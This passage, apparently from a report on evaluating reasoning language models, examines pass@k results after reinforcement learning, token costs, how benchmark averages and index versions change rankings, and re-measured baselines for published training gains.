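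In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics and then on code. On LiveCodeBench v6, the trained 7-billion-parameter model stayed about 10 points ahead of its starting model at every $k$ up to 1,024. It also solved 30 problems on LiveCodeBench v5, 23 on v6 and three on AIME 2024 that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts.

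The curve is better evidence than the counts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing it in all 64 attempts, so the starting model could probably already solve some of the "new" problems. The 10-point lead at 1,024 attempts is much harder to explain this way.

The starting models may account for some of the disagreement. Most of the ones Yue and colleagues tested had not learned from a stronger reasoning model, while the AceReason models had. But Yue and colleagues also tested DeepCoder-14B, which started from a distilled DeepSeek model, and report the usual pattern for it. The choice of training problems probably matters too. In later stages, the AceReason team dropped mathematics problems that the model solved in more than six of 16 attempts.

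*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why training only on problems the model fails might help. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 but can hardly raise pass@256, and it may make the model lose rare solutions to other problems. In the paper's experiments, training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult tests.

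They also compared the standard group-based method, GRPO, with their own method, BBG, which concentrates on problems that the model rarely or never solves. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Test | Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Starting model | 64.5 | 83.8 | 90.8 | 94.0 | 96.2 |
| | GRPO | 77.5 | 84.6 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
| | BBG | 75.6 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.6 |
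| AIME 2025 | Starting model | 7.4 | 16.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 | 53.3 |
| | GRPO | 10.8 | 19.1 | 26.3 | 36.2 | 46.7 |
| | BBG | 9.9 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 46.8 | 63.3 |

GRPO leads in the first column on both tests, but by $k$ = 256 it scores below the starting model on both. The AIME differences at $k$ = 256 are only two or three problems out of 30, so the MATH-500 results are more reliable.

Gains and losses can also happen in the same training run. Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on AIME 2024. Its GRPO-trained model had a pass@1,024 of 25% on problems that the starting model never solved,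 but the score on the full test fell from 77.7% to 74.4%. The 25% may be partly luck, because the starting model would probably solve a few of those problems with fresh samples.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can solve previously unsolvable problems by getting better at steps it already knows. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Its chance of completing the solution is about 1 in 70,000, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If the model improves to 95% per step, the chance rises to 7.7%, and 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success.

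*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also points to modest changes, concluding that RLVR training affects what a model tends to write but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. This is compatible with the 50-step example, where better habits are enough to improve the result.

Other training methods can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its starting model at every $k$ they tested. A model learns nothing under ordinary GRPO from problems it can't solve, but *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that training on 128 such problems with guidance from a teacher raised AIME scores at every $k$ up to 256.

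Standard reinforcement learning seems to improve reliability much more than it widens the range of solvable problems, and longer training on problems the model already solves can narrow that range. The AceReason results suggest that this outcome is avoidable. NVIDIA's headline gain of 14.7 points in mathematics could reflect either greater reliability or a wider range, because pass@1 averages success rates and doesn't show whether any of them started at zero.

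Adding a pass@8 column helps only a little. Xu, Lan and colleagues trained a self-criticizing model and ran it without having it write its critiques. Its average pass@8 was 68.9, up from 60.7 for the starting model. That gain is encouraging because it is slightly larger than the one at pass@1. But on AIME 2025, GRPO was still ahead at $k$ = 8, by 22.6 to 20.9, and fell behind at larger $k$.

Model size may also matter. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), the advantage from reinforcement learning stayed large up to $k$ = 16 for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters but shrank for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same size as the model NVIDIA trained.

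### The length and cost of an answer

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ widely in response length. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes average response length in its results table. The rows below are all versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the scores are averages over six tests. The last column, which is not in the original, divides length by score to give a rough number of tokens per correct answer.

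| Training | Average score | Tokens per response | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on written solutions, then reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 10,832 | 22,000 |
| LUFFY, which mixes a stronger model's solutions into reinforcement learning | 49.7 | 1,762 | 3,500 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.5 | 653 | 1,400 |
| MIFO, the paper's own method | 54.3 | 1,067 | 2,000 |

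The first two models have nearly the same score, but the first writes six times as much. The model trained only with reinforcement learning has the lowest score but writes the least per correct answer. That tradeoff is good only for a user who can recognize a wrong answer and try again.

One way to compare such models fairly is to measure accuracy at a fixed token budget $T$:

$$\text{accuracy}(T) = \frac{\text{samples that are right and at most } T \text{ tokens long}}{\text{all samples}}$$

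An evaluator who has stored the responses and their lengths can calculate this for any $T$ up to the original limit. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time but always needs 12,000 tokens, while another is right 50% of the time and always needs 2,000. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, they score 0% and 50%. With 12,000 tokens, the first model leads by 10 points if each model answers once. But the second could use the same budget to generate six answers and take a vote, which might reverse the order. The formula can slightly underestimate models that adapt to a limit, since they might have finished earlier if they had been given the budget.

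Zhu, Zhang and colleagues put token counts in brackets beside every score in their main table and cap ordinary responses at 10,000 tokens. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, four ways of generating answers have average scores between 53.3 and 54.2. Asking the model for terse drafts uses the fewest tokens, at 4,900 per question. Best-of-N, which generates several full answers and selects one, uses the most, at 21,800.

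The cap probably lowers some scores. On AIME 2024, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 20.0, well below DeepSeek-AI's own figure.

GUARD, a method proposed by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, averages 59.8 on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 51.3 for ordinary generation. Part of GUARD cuts the reasoning short if the model starts to reconsider with less than a fifth of the budget left. Without that part, the average falls to 53.0. Most of the gain therefore depends on stopping in time, and it might shrink with a larger budget.

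Token counts are a reasonable measure of cost for models of the same size, but a token from a large model usually takes more computation, and companies set their own prices. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began to publish cost and time per task for its Intelligence Index, dividing the total for a full run by the number of tasks. Three of the results were:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
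|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $0.99 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | $0.04 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than GPT-5.5 at almost twice the cost, and 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 45 times the cost. Time per task can also differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes, more than twice as long as the stronger Opus 4.8, because it wrote more tokens.

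## How category subscores and overall averages are formed

One model rarely leads in every column of a ten-column results table, so developers and leaderboards often combine the columns into a subscore for each category or into one overall average. The result depends on both the scores and their weights, and changing the weights can reverse the order of two models.

### Three averages and their weights

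Suppose a table covers $B$ benchmarks, and a model scores $s_b$ on benchmark $b$, which has $n_b$ items. The micro average gives every item the same weight, and the macro average gives every benchmark the same weight:

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{b} n_b s_b}{\sum_{b} n_b}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} s_b$$

The mean of category means gives every category the same weight. It averages the $B_c$ benchmarks within each category $c$, and then averages the $C$ results:

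$$\text{category mean} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\frac{1}{B_c}\sum_{b \in c} s_b\right)$$

Take six of the tests in the VibeThinker-3B table: AIME 2025 and IMO-AnswerBench for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for coding, GPQA Diamond for knowledge, and IFEval and IFBench for instruction following. With the full version 6 of LiveCodeBench, they have 2,518 items. The weight of a single item then depends heavily on the method:

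| Method | One AIME item | One LiveCodeBench item | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro average | 0.04% | 0.04% | 1 |
| Macro average | 0.56% | 0.016% | 35 |
| Mean of category means | 0.42% | 0.024% | 18 |

In the macro average, solving one more AIME problem raises a model's overall score by more than half a point. A model would have to solve 35 more programming problems to gain as much.

The choice of method also affects reported gains. Xu, Lan and colleagues trained a self-criticizing model that gained 7.2 points in their macro average over five mathematics tests. A micro average of the same gains is lower, at 6.2 points, because the two largest gains were on the two smallest tests. Most reports use macro averages, though the report on the reasoning model K2-Think uses a micro average for mathematics.

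A micro average should give each item equal weight, however many answers were generated for it. Xu and colleagues took 64 samples of each AIME problem and 8 of each programming problem. Pooling all the answers and computing the share that are correct would give each AIME problem eight times the weight of a programming problem.

### A ranking that depends on the headings

An overall average calculated from the VibeThinker-3B tables depends on whether it gives equal weight to each column or each category. Five of the ten columns are mathematics, two are coding, two are instruction following and one is knowledge. Mathematics therefore makes up 50% of an average over columns but 25% of an average over categories. The weight of GPQA Diamond, the only knowledge benchmark, rises from 10% to 25% when averaging over categories instead of columns.

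This is enough to reverse the order of two 14-billion-parameter models, Ministral-3-Reasoning and Phi4-Reasoning-Plus. Over the ten columns, grouped here by category, the averages are

$$\text{Ministral: } \frac{385.1 + 81.1 + 71.2 + 106.2}{10} = 64.4, \qquad \text{Phi4: } \frac{305.0 + 71.2 + 81.9 + 136.6}{10} = 59.5$$

Dividing each of those sums by its number of columns gives the category means, and averaging these puts Phi4 ahead:

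$$\text{Ministral: } \frac{77.0 + 40.6 + 71.2 + 53.1}{4} = 60.5, \qquad \text{Phi4: } \frac{61.0 + 35.6 + 81.9 + 68.3}{4} = 61.7$$

Ministral scores 16 points higher than Phi4 in mathematics, while Phi4 scores 15 points higher in instruction following. The average over columns favours Ministral because the table has more mathematics tests than instruction-following tests.

However, this reversal depends on Phi4's 81.9 on GPQA Diamond, the probable copying error noted earlier. With the corrected 69.3, Phi4's average over categories is 58.6 and Ministral leads by both methods. The 12.6-point error changes the average over columns by 1.3 points and the average over categories by 3.2, so a category with only one test also makes the total more sensitive to errors in that test.

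With the corrected score, Phi4 changes places with a different model, the 7-billion-parameter OpenReasoning-Nemotron:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Knowledge | Instruction | Over ten columns | Over four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 72.3 | 45.4 | 61.1 | 37.7 | 58.9 | 54.1 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus, corrected | 61.0 | 35.6 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 58.2 | 58.6 |

OpenReasoning-Nemotron leads by 0.6 points when the overall score is the average of the columns, but trails by more than 4 points when it is the average of the category subscores. For someone who wants a model for contest problems, its lead in mathematics and coding matters more than either average.

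The averaging method also affects the gap between VibeThinker-3B and GPT-OSS-120B. VibeThinker-3B trails by 0.4 points in the average over columns (80.2 to 80.6) and by 1.9 points in the average over categories (75.6 to 77.5), because its weakest result relative to GPT-OSS-120B is on GPQA Diamond.

An average over categories is harder to inflate by adding benchmarks than an average over columns. A developer whose model is good at mathematics could raise its column average by adding three more mathematics contests, but this would raise its category average much less. The developer can still influence the category average by deciding whether science is a category of its own or shares one with mathematics.

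### Hidden weights

Two columns with equal weights can have very different effects on a ranking. The gap between models $X$ and $Y$ in a weighted average is

$$\text{gap} = \sum_b w_b\,(s_{X,b} - s_{Y,b})$$

so a column in which scores are far apart matters more than one in which they are close together. Among the ten small reference models, IFEval scores run from 44.0 to 89.8 and OJBench scores from 5.2 to 25.9. IFEval can therefore separate two of these models by more than twice as much. Among the sixteen leading models it is the other way round, with a range of 15 points on IFEval and 35 on OJBench.

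One large gain would also raise an average of NVIDIA's headline gains. The five gains in *Scaling Up RL* average 25.3 points, and logic puzzles account for 43% of the total. Without the puzzles, the average is 18.0. A good deal of the puzzle gain probably came from the model learning to format its answers, which would have inflated an overall average.

One remedy is to standardize each column before averaging, by subtracting the mean of all the models' scores and dividing by their standard deviation:

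$$z_{X,b} = \frac{s_{X,b} - \text{mean}_b}{\text{SD}_b}$$

Standardizing the scores in each column gives every column the same spread. But if every model scores between 93 and 94 on a test, standardizing magnifies differences that are probably noise. A model's standardized score also depends on which other models are in the table.

Guessing also changes a benchmark's effective weight in an average. Random guessing scores about 25% on GPQA Diamond, which adds 2.5 points to an average over ten columns or 6.3 to one over four categories. Because only 75 points remain above chance, differences in knowledge affect the average less than they would on a test with open answers. With the correction for guessing described earlier, VibeThinker-3B's score falls from 70.2 to 60.3 and GPT-OSS-120B's from 80.1 to 73.5, and the gap between their four-category averages grows from 1.9 to 2.7 points.

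Blank cells can do more damage than either, because they change which tests go into the average. Gemma-4-it, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, has no score on OJBench, the hardest test for small models. Compare it with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which has a full row:

| Columns averaged | Gemma-4-it | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| All those with a score | 70.4 (nine) | 68.1 (ten) |
| The nine that both models have | 70.4 | 73.0 |

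Gemma seems to lead by more than 2 points only because Qwen3.5-4B's average includes an extra test, on which it scored 23.5. In an average over categories, Gemma's coding score would be its LiveCodeBench score alone, 72.0, and Qwen3.5-4B's would be 42.8, even though the two models are only 10 points apart on LiveCodeBench.

The safest approach is to average only the columns in which every compared model has a score. This can leave very few columns in a table with as many blanks as the table of leading models. An evaluator can also estimate the missing scores from a model's other results, but should label them as estimates.

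### Win rates and average ranks

Some leaderboards avoid differences of scale by counting wins. On each benchmark, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, and the mean win rate averages this over benchmarks. The average rank contains the same information. With $M$ models, no ties and no blank cells,

$$\text{mean win rate} = \frac{M - \text{average rank}}{M - 1}$$

Neither measure is affected by guessing floors, wide spreads, or the size of a win. Ministral's lead over Qwen3.5-4B on AIME 2026, 85.0 to 84.0, counts as much as Qwen3.5-4B's lead on IFBench, 59.2 to 32.3.

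A stranger property is that the order of two models can depend on a third. Ministral and Qwen3.5-4B each beat the other on five of the ten tests, so they tie if nobody else is in the table. Adding one more model from the VibeThinker-3B table breaks the tie in either direction:

| Third model | Ministral's mean win rate | Qwen3.5-4B's mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 70% | 60% |
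| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60% | 65% |

Including OpenReasoning-Nemotron in the comparison helps Ministral relative to Qwen3.5-4B, because OpenReasoning-Nemotron scores below Ministral but above Qwen3.5-4B on IMO-AnswerBench and LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scores between Ministral and Qwen3.5-4B on five tests, and Qwen3.5-4B is the higher of the two on three of them. Including either model would not change the others' average scores, since each average depends only on that model's own results.

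This has happened on the leaderboard for HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford University. HELM ranked models by mean win rate. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2023) found that removing a low-ranked model could change which model came first, even though neither of the top two models had changed.

Win rates are reasonable for comparing a fixed group of models run on the same benchmarks, but poor for comparing results across reports, because each report uses its own group of reference models.

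### Points and relative gains

There are at least three ways to express an improvement from $s_0$ to $s_1$, where both are percentages:

$$\text{points} = s_1 - s_0, \qquad \text{relative gain} = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{s_0}, \qquad \text{errors removed} = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{100 - s_0}$$

The table applies them to four results. Two come from adding CLR, the weighted vote over 32 solutions, to VibeThinker-3B. The other two come from the experiments in which Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO.

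| Change | Before | After | Points | Relative gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLR, AIME 2025 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 5.3 | 6% | 62% |
| CLR, GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 72.9 | 2.7 | 4% | 9% |
| GRPO, MATH-500 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 13.0 | 20% | 37% |
| GRPO, AIME 2025 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 46% | 4% |

The largest gain in points is on MATH-500, the largest relative gain is GRPO's on AIME 2025, and CLR removes the largest share of errors on AIME 2025. GRPO's relative gain of 46% amounts to about one more problem out of 30.

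Relative gains are especially misleading in averages, because tests with low starting scores dominate the result. The two GRPO gains average 8.2 points, or 33% when each is measured relative to its starting score. But the model's average score rose by only 23%, from 36.0 to 44.2. A reader who sees "an average improvement of 33%" can't tell which calculation the developer used. Points are the safest choice for a headline if the starting score is next to them.

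NVIDIA's report uses a per cent sign for gains in points, so readers can mistake them for relative gains. If a model scores 33.8% on a science test, a gain of 25.1 points raises its score to 58.9%, while a relative gain of 25.1% raises it only to 42.3%.

The same report gives both 14.7 and 15.7 for mathematics, which combines six benchmarks, so the two figures could come from different methods of averaging. The report also gives two figures each for science and instruction following, but averaging can't explain those differences because each category has only one test.

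A mix of percentage points and relative gains doesn't explain the different figures either. If the instruction-following gain were both 18.1 points and 22.0%, the starting score would be 18.1 / 0.22 = 82.3 and the final score would exceed 100. The mathematics and science pairs fail the same check. The most likely remaining explanations are different versions of the model or separate test runs.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

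The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall score, is a weighted average of category scores. According to its methodology page, the current version weights four categories at 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model, so the index avoids many of the problems caused by missing scores and scores taken from other sources.

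An overall score doesn't show how much a model's results vary between categories. In a gallery of models kept by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0. Its category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, so its highest score is about three times its lowest.

Within categories, the tests have different weights. CritPt, a set of 40 research-level physics problems, makes up 10% of the index. AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall, has 3,000 questions and makes up 15%. One physics problem therefore counts 50 times as much as one factual question.

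Some scores also need converting before they can go into the average. AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, produces an Elo rating, a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts it with

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. At a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 points on the index. With 1,000 in the denominator it would be worth 1.5, so the formula is effectively part of the weighting.

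A comparison of two OpenAI models on version 4.3 shows the effect of spread. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53, six points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of AA-Omniscience measures how often a model makes up an answer when it doesn't get the question right, and this rate fell from 92% to 51%. That component has only 5% of the weight, but the 41-point drop added 2.05 points to the index, about a third of the total gain.

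The company changed the index repeatedly during 2026. These were the main changes to its contents:

| Version | Month | Category weights | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | agents, coding, science, general: 25% each | AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench, MMLU-Pro | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 | June | agents 34%, coding 24%, science 24%, general 18% | IFBench | newer versions of three agentic tests |
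| 4.2 | September | agents 30%, coding 20%, science 20%, general 30% | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September | unchanged | a customer-service test for banking | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 5.0 | October | knowledge work, coding, science, general: 25% each | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond |

Within nine months, Artificial Analysis removed from its index the tests that usually appear in a reasoning model's results table. It dropped IFBench in June because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough, and GPQA Diamond in September, citing saturation (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5.0 also replaced Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, with HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions, and CritPt with a hard part of its second version. None of the nine tests in version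 5.0 is the same as it was in version 4.0.

Harder tests lower the scores of models that haven't changed. As The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports, the top score was 73 before version 4.0 and 50 after it. Later revisions had similar effects on individual models:

| Model | 4.0, June | 4.1, June | 4.1.1, September | 4.3, September | 5.0, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 | 62 | 50 | |
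| Claude Fable 5.1 | | | 66 | 53 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 61 | 47 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | 53 | 57 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its launch on June 9, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 60 a week later on version 4.1. Its rise to 62 probably comes from version 4.1.1, an August update that improved the grading and raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 both times Artificial Analysis (2026) compared them on the same version of its index, by 66 to 62 on September 1 and by 53 to 50 on version 4.3. Comparing scores from different versions, such as Fable 5's 64.9 in June and Fable 5.1's 53 in September, would wrongly suggest that the newer model was much worse.

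A change of version can hide progress over time in the same way. On version 4.0, the top score rose from 50 in January to 64.9 by June. The top score in September was 53, but on a different version, so comparing it with January's 50 makes it look as if models barely improved in eight months.

Adding a constant to the older scores can't fix this, because models are good at different things and each change of tests affects them differently. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, Claude Fable 5 lost 12 points, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14. GPT-6 Astra then gained 4 points when version 5.0 replaced 4.3.

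Gaps between groups of models can change too. In announcing version 5.0, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) had grown from 3 points to 12. The new mix of tests probably suits open-weight models less, although newly released models may account for some of the change.

An index needs updates to stay useful, but updates make its new scores harder to compare with old ones. Artificial Analysis had held back updates to keep scores stable during several large model launches, but by September its older tests were too easy for the leading models. Readers can usually still compare two models by looking up both on the current version, since the company retests many older models. It also helps to record the version number with any score they want to use later. For trends over longer periods, Artificial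 Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0, and groups such as Epoch AI link different tests through a statistical model of ability.

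## Comparing a small trained model with larger models

A report on a small reasoning model usually claims that training improved the model and that the trained model performs as well as much larger ones. Checking the first claim requires a comparison with the starting model, and checking the second requires a comparison with the larger reference models. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, training can add 15 points to a weak model's score and still leave it near the bottom of the table.

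Many tables have evidence for only one of the claims. The two main tables in the VibeThinker-3B report have rows for 32 other models but none for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the starting model. The omission does little harm here because Hochlehnert and colleagues, in their re-evaluation of published models, measured 0.0% on AIME 2025 for Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family with no reasoning training. Nearly all of VibeThinker-3B's 91.4 must therefore come from Sina Weibo's later training. The missing row would matter a great deal if the starting model already reasoned well, as NVIDIA's does.

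### Conditions for a fair comparison

The same seven conditions matter in both comparisons, but they tend to fail in different ways.

| Condition | Against the starting model | Against larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | One program extracts and marks both models' answers | The same, or a wide margin for scores copied from other reports |
| Prompt | A format the starting model can follow, with worked examples if it needs them | Each model's recommended chat template |
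| Token limit | High enough for the starting model to finish, since it often rambles | High enough for whichever model writes most |
| Attempts | The same number behind each answer | Voting or selection for every model or for none |
| Reasoning effort | The same setting | Each model's highest setting, or settings of similar cost |
| Model version | The exact checkpoint from which training began | The newest version available, named in full |
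| Outside help | The same tools and helper models, or none | The same |

A fair comparison sometimes requires different settings for different models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lose accuracy without their chat template, while some base models do well with no template at all. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore put some at a disadvantage. The researchers recommend tuning the sampling settings separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across all the tests. This is fair only if the evaluator tunes the other models as thoroughly as the new one.

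Access to tools can raise a model's score more than a large increase in size. OpenAI reports that GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller of its two open models, scores 98.7% on AIME 2025 with tools. The VibeThinker-3B table lists 91.7 for the same model at high effort. A reader who compared the 98.7% with another model's score without tools would be comparing two different kinds of test.

A model's name may not fully identify what was tested, because anyone can host an open-weight model and hosts don't all run it the same way. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, notes that Artificial Analysis found inconsistent results for GPT-OSS-120B across hosting companies. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, now publishes a tool for checking hosts against its own service. For AIME 2025, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* specifies a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95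 and a limit of 98,304 tokens. The official service averages 98.4 over 32 samples with these settings. If a host scores much lower with the same settings, the host is probably at fault.

"Larger" is ambiguous too, because many big models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The name Qwen3-235B-A22B means 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. Willison lists Kimi K2 Thinking at one trillion total and 32 billion active. A 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token needs roughly as much computation per token as Kimi K2 Thinking, but far less memory. VibeThinker-3B is small in both total and active parameters.

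### Understated starting models

If a paper reports the starting model's score as 10 points too low, it overstates the gain from training by 10 points. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this error in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning by comparing each paper's score for its starting model with the official score or one from a standardized evaluation. Most of the papers reported a starting score well below the official or standardized one, and in several, even the trained model scored below it.

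One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, drew attention by reporting that even random rewards improved a model's mathematics. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored about 49% on MATH-500 in that paper, but 64.3% when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it. The table recalculates the reported gains with 64.3% as the starting score.

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain, in points | Implied final score | Gain over 64.3 |
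|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78 | 14 |
| Agreement with the model's majority answer | 26.5 | 76 | 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74 | 9 |
| Correct answers, with a single training problem | 24.4 | 73 | 9 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 | 70 | 6 |
| Correct format | 16.4 | 65 | 1 |

Measured from the higher starting score, the gain from format rewards almost disappears and the gain from random rewards falls to 6 points. Chandak and colleagues conclude that training may have mostly taught these models to handle the test format, and that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have done the same without training.

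The last column is open to a serious objection because it subtracts a score measured with one harness from a score measured with another. If the better harness would also have added 15 points to every trained model, the original gains would be correct. The proper test is to run both models through the same harness, but most of the papers had apparently not released their trained weights. Alibaba's official score of 55.4 for this model doesn't settle the question either, because it is for the full MATH set, with four worked examples in the prompt.

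The 64.3 looks sound. It comes from a paper that Prabhu also worked on, but Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured 64.5 for the same model in the pass@k experiments described earlier. A better harness also probably helps the starting model more than the trained ones. When Yin and colleagues repaired the line breaks in their models' programs, the starting model gained 33 points and the trained ones gained less than one. So the true gain from random rewards is probably nearer to 6 points than to 21. The papers' evidence was too weak for their conclusions, though their training methods may still work.

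The surprising results were also largely confined to Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* reports in its abstract that rewards that work for Qwen models often fail for Llama and OLMo models. Robert and Qader therefore ask for a replication outside the Qwen family. They also ask for a comparison with null or random training information, equal computing budgets, and a check of older benchmarks against newer ones. The comparison with null or random information is a useful addition to the seven conditions above, because a trained model can beat its starting model in a fair test even when the supposed cause of the improvement contributes nothing.

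### Published gains measured again

Hochlehnert and colleagues had the weights for many other models, so they could test trained models alongside their starting models. Nine of the trained models came from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, which NVIDIA also used as its starting model. They allowed these nine and the starting model up to 32,768 tokens, with tuned settings and an appropriate chat template, and averaged scores over ten runs on AIME and AMC and three runs on the other tests. The starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025.

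The table lists the gains of seven of the trained models. It leaves out two whose developers trained them mainly to give shorter answers. The last column shows the average gain across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| Trained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
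| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.4 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 | +3.1 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +4.5 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.6 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the retest, its three models scored about the same as the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that the gains of these recent methods on AIME 2024 fall entirely within the variation in the starting model's own scores, and that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

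That is a little too harsh. The variation in question is the spread of single runs, which is the right yardstick for a paper that reports one lucky run. The retested scores are averages of ten runs and vary much less. For STILL-3, whose single runs have a standard deviation of 5.5 points against the starting model's 4.8, the sampling error of the AIME 2024 gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.8^2 + 5.5^2}{10}} = 2.3 \text{ points}$$

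The gain of 6.0 is more than twice that, so STILL-3 is probably better on those 30 problems. But its gain on AIME 2025 is much smaller, so the improvement may not be as large on other problems. FastCuRL's average gain is almost identical to DeepScaleR's, so it seems odd to call one a success and the other a disappointment.

NVIDIA reports a headline gain of 14.7 points in mathematics on six tests with the same names as those in this table, three times the best average gain here. NVIDIA ran the starting model itself, with a large token limit and 16 samples per item, so an understated starting score is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Much longer training is a more likely explanation.

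The choice of starting model can also make a method look better than it is. Oat-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model, started from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math, and reinforcement learning raised its MATH-500 score from 64.3 to 79.4. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same base model scores 82.9. Hochlehnert and colleagues take such results as evidence that ordinary instruction tuning is still superior. Over all six tests, however, Oat-Zero has a slightly higher average, 43.4 against 42.1, mostly because it does much better on AIME 2024. Either way, a 15-point gain over the base model looks less impressive when a free alternative is about as good.

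### K2-Think

K2-Think is the clearest case of an unequal comparison with larger models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in Abu Dhabi, launched it with the technology company G42 on September 9, 2025. In the announcement, MBZUAI (2025) claimed that the model, with 32 billion parameters, "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger". *K2-Think*, the technical report (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), lists GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 among the models that the model matches or surpasses. The factor of 20 comes from DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters.

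The main evidence was a micro average over four sets of competition problems, on which K2-Think scored 68.0, GPT-OSS-120B 67.2 and DeepSeek V3.1 64.4. Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab soon published a critique that disputed almost every part of this comparison. Readers can check much of the critique against the K2-Think report.

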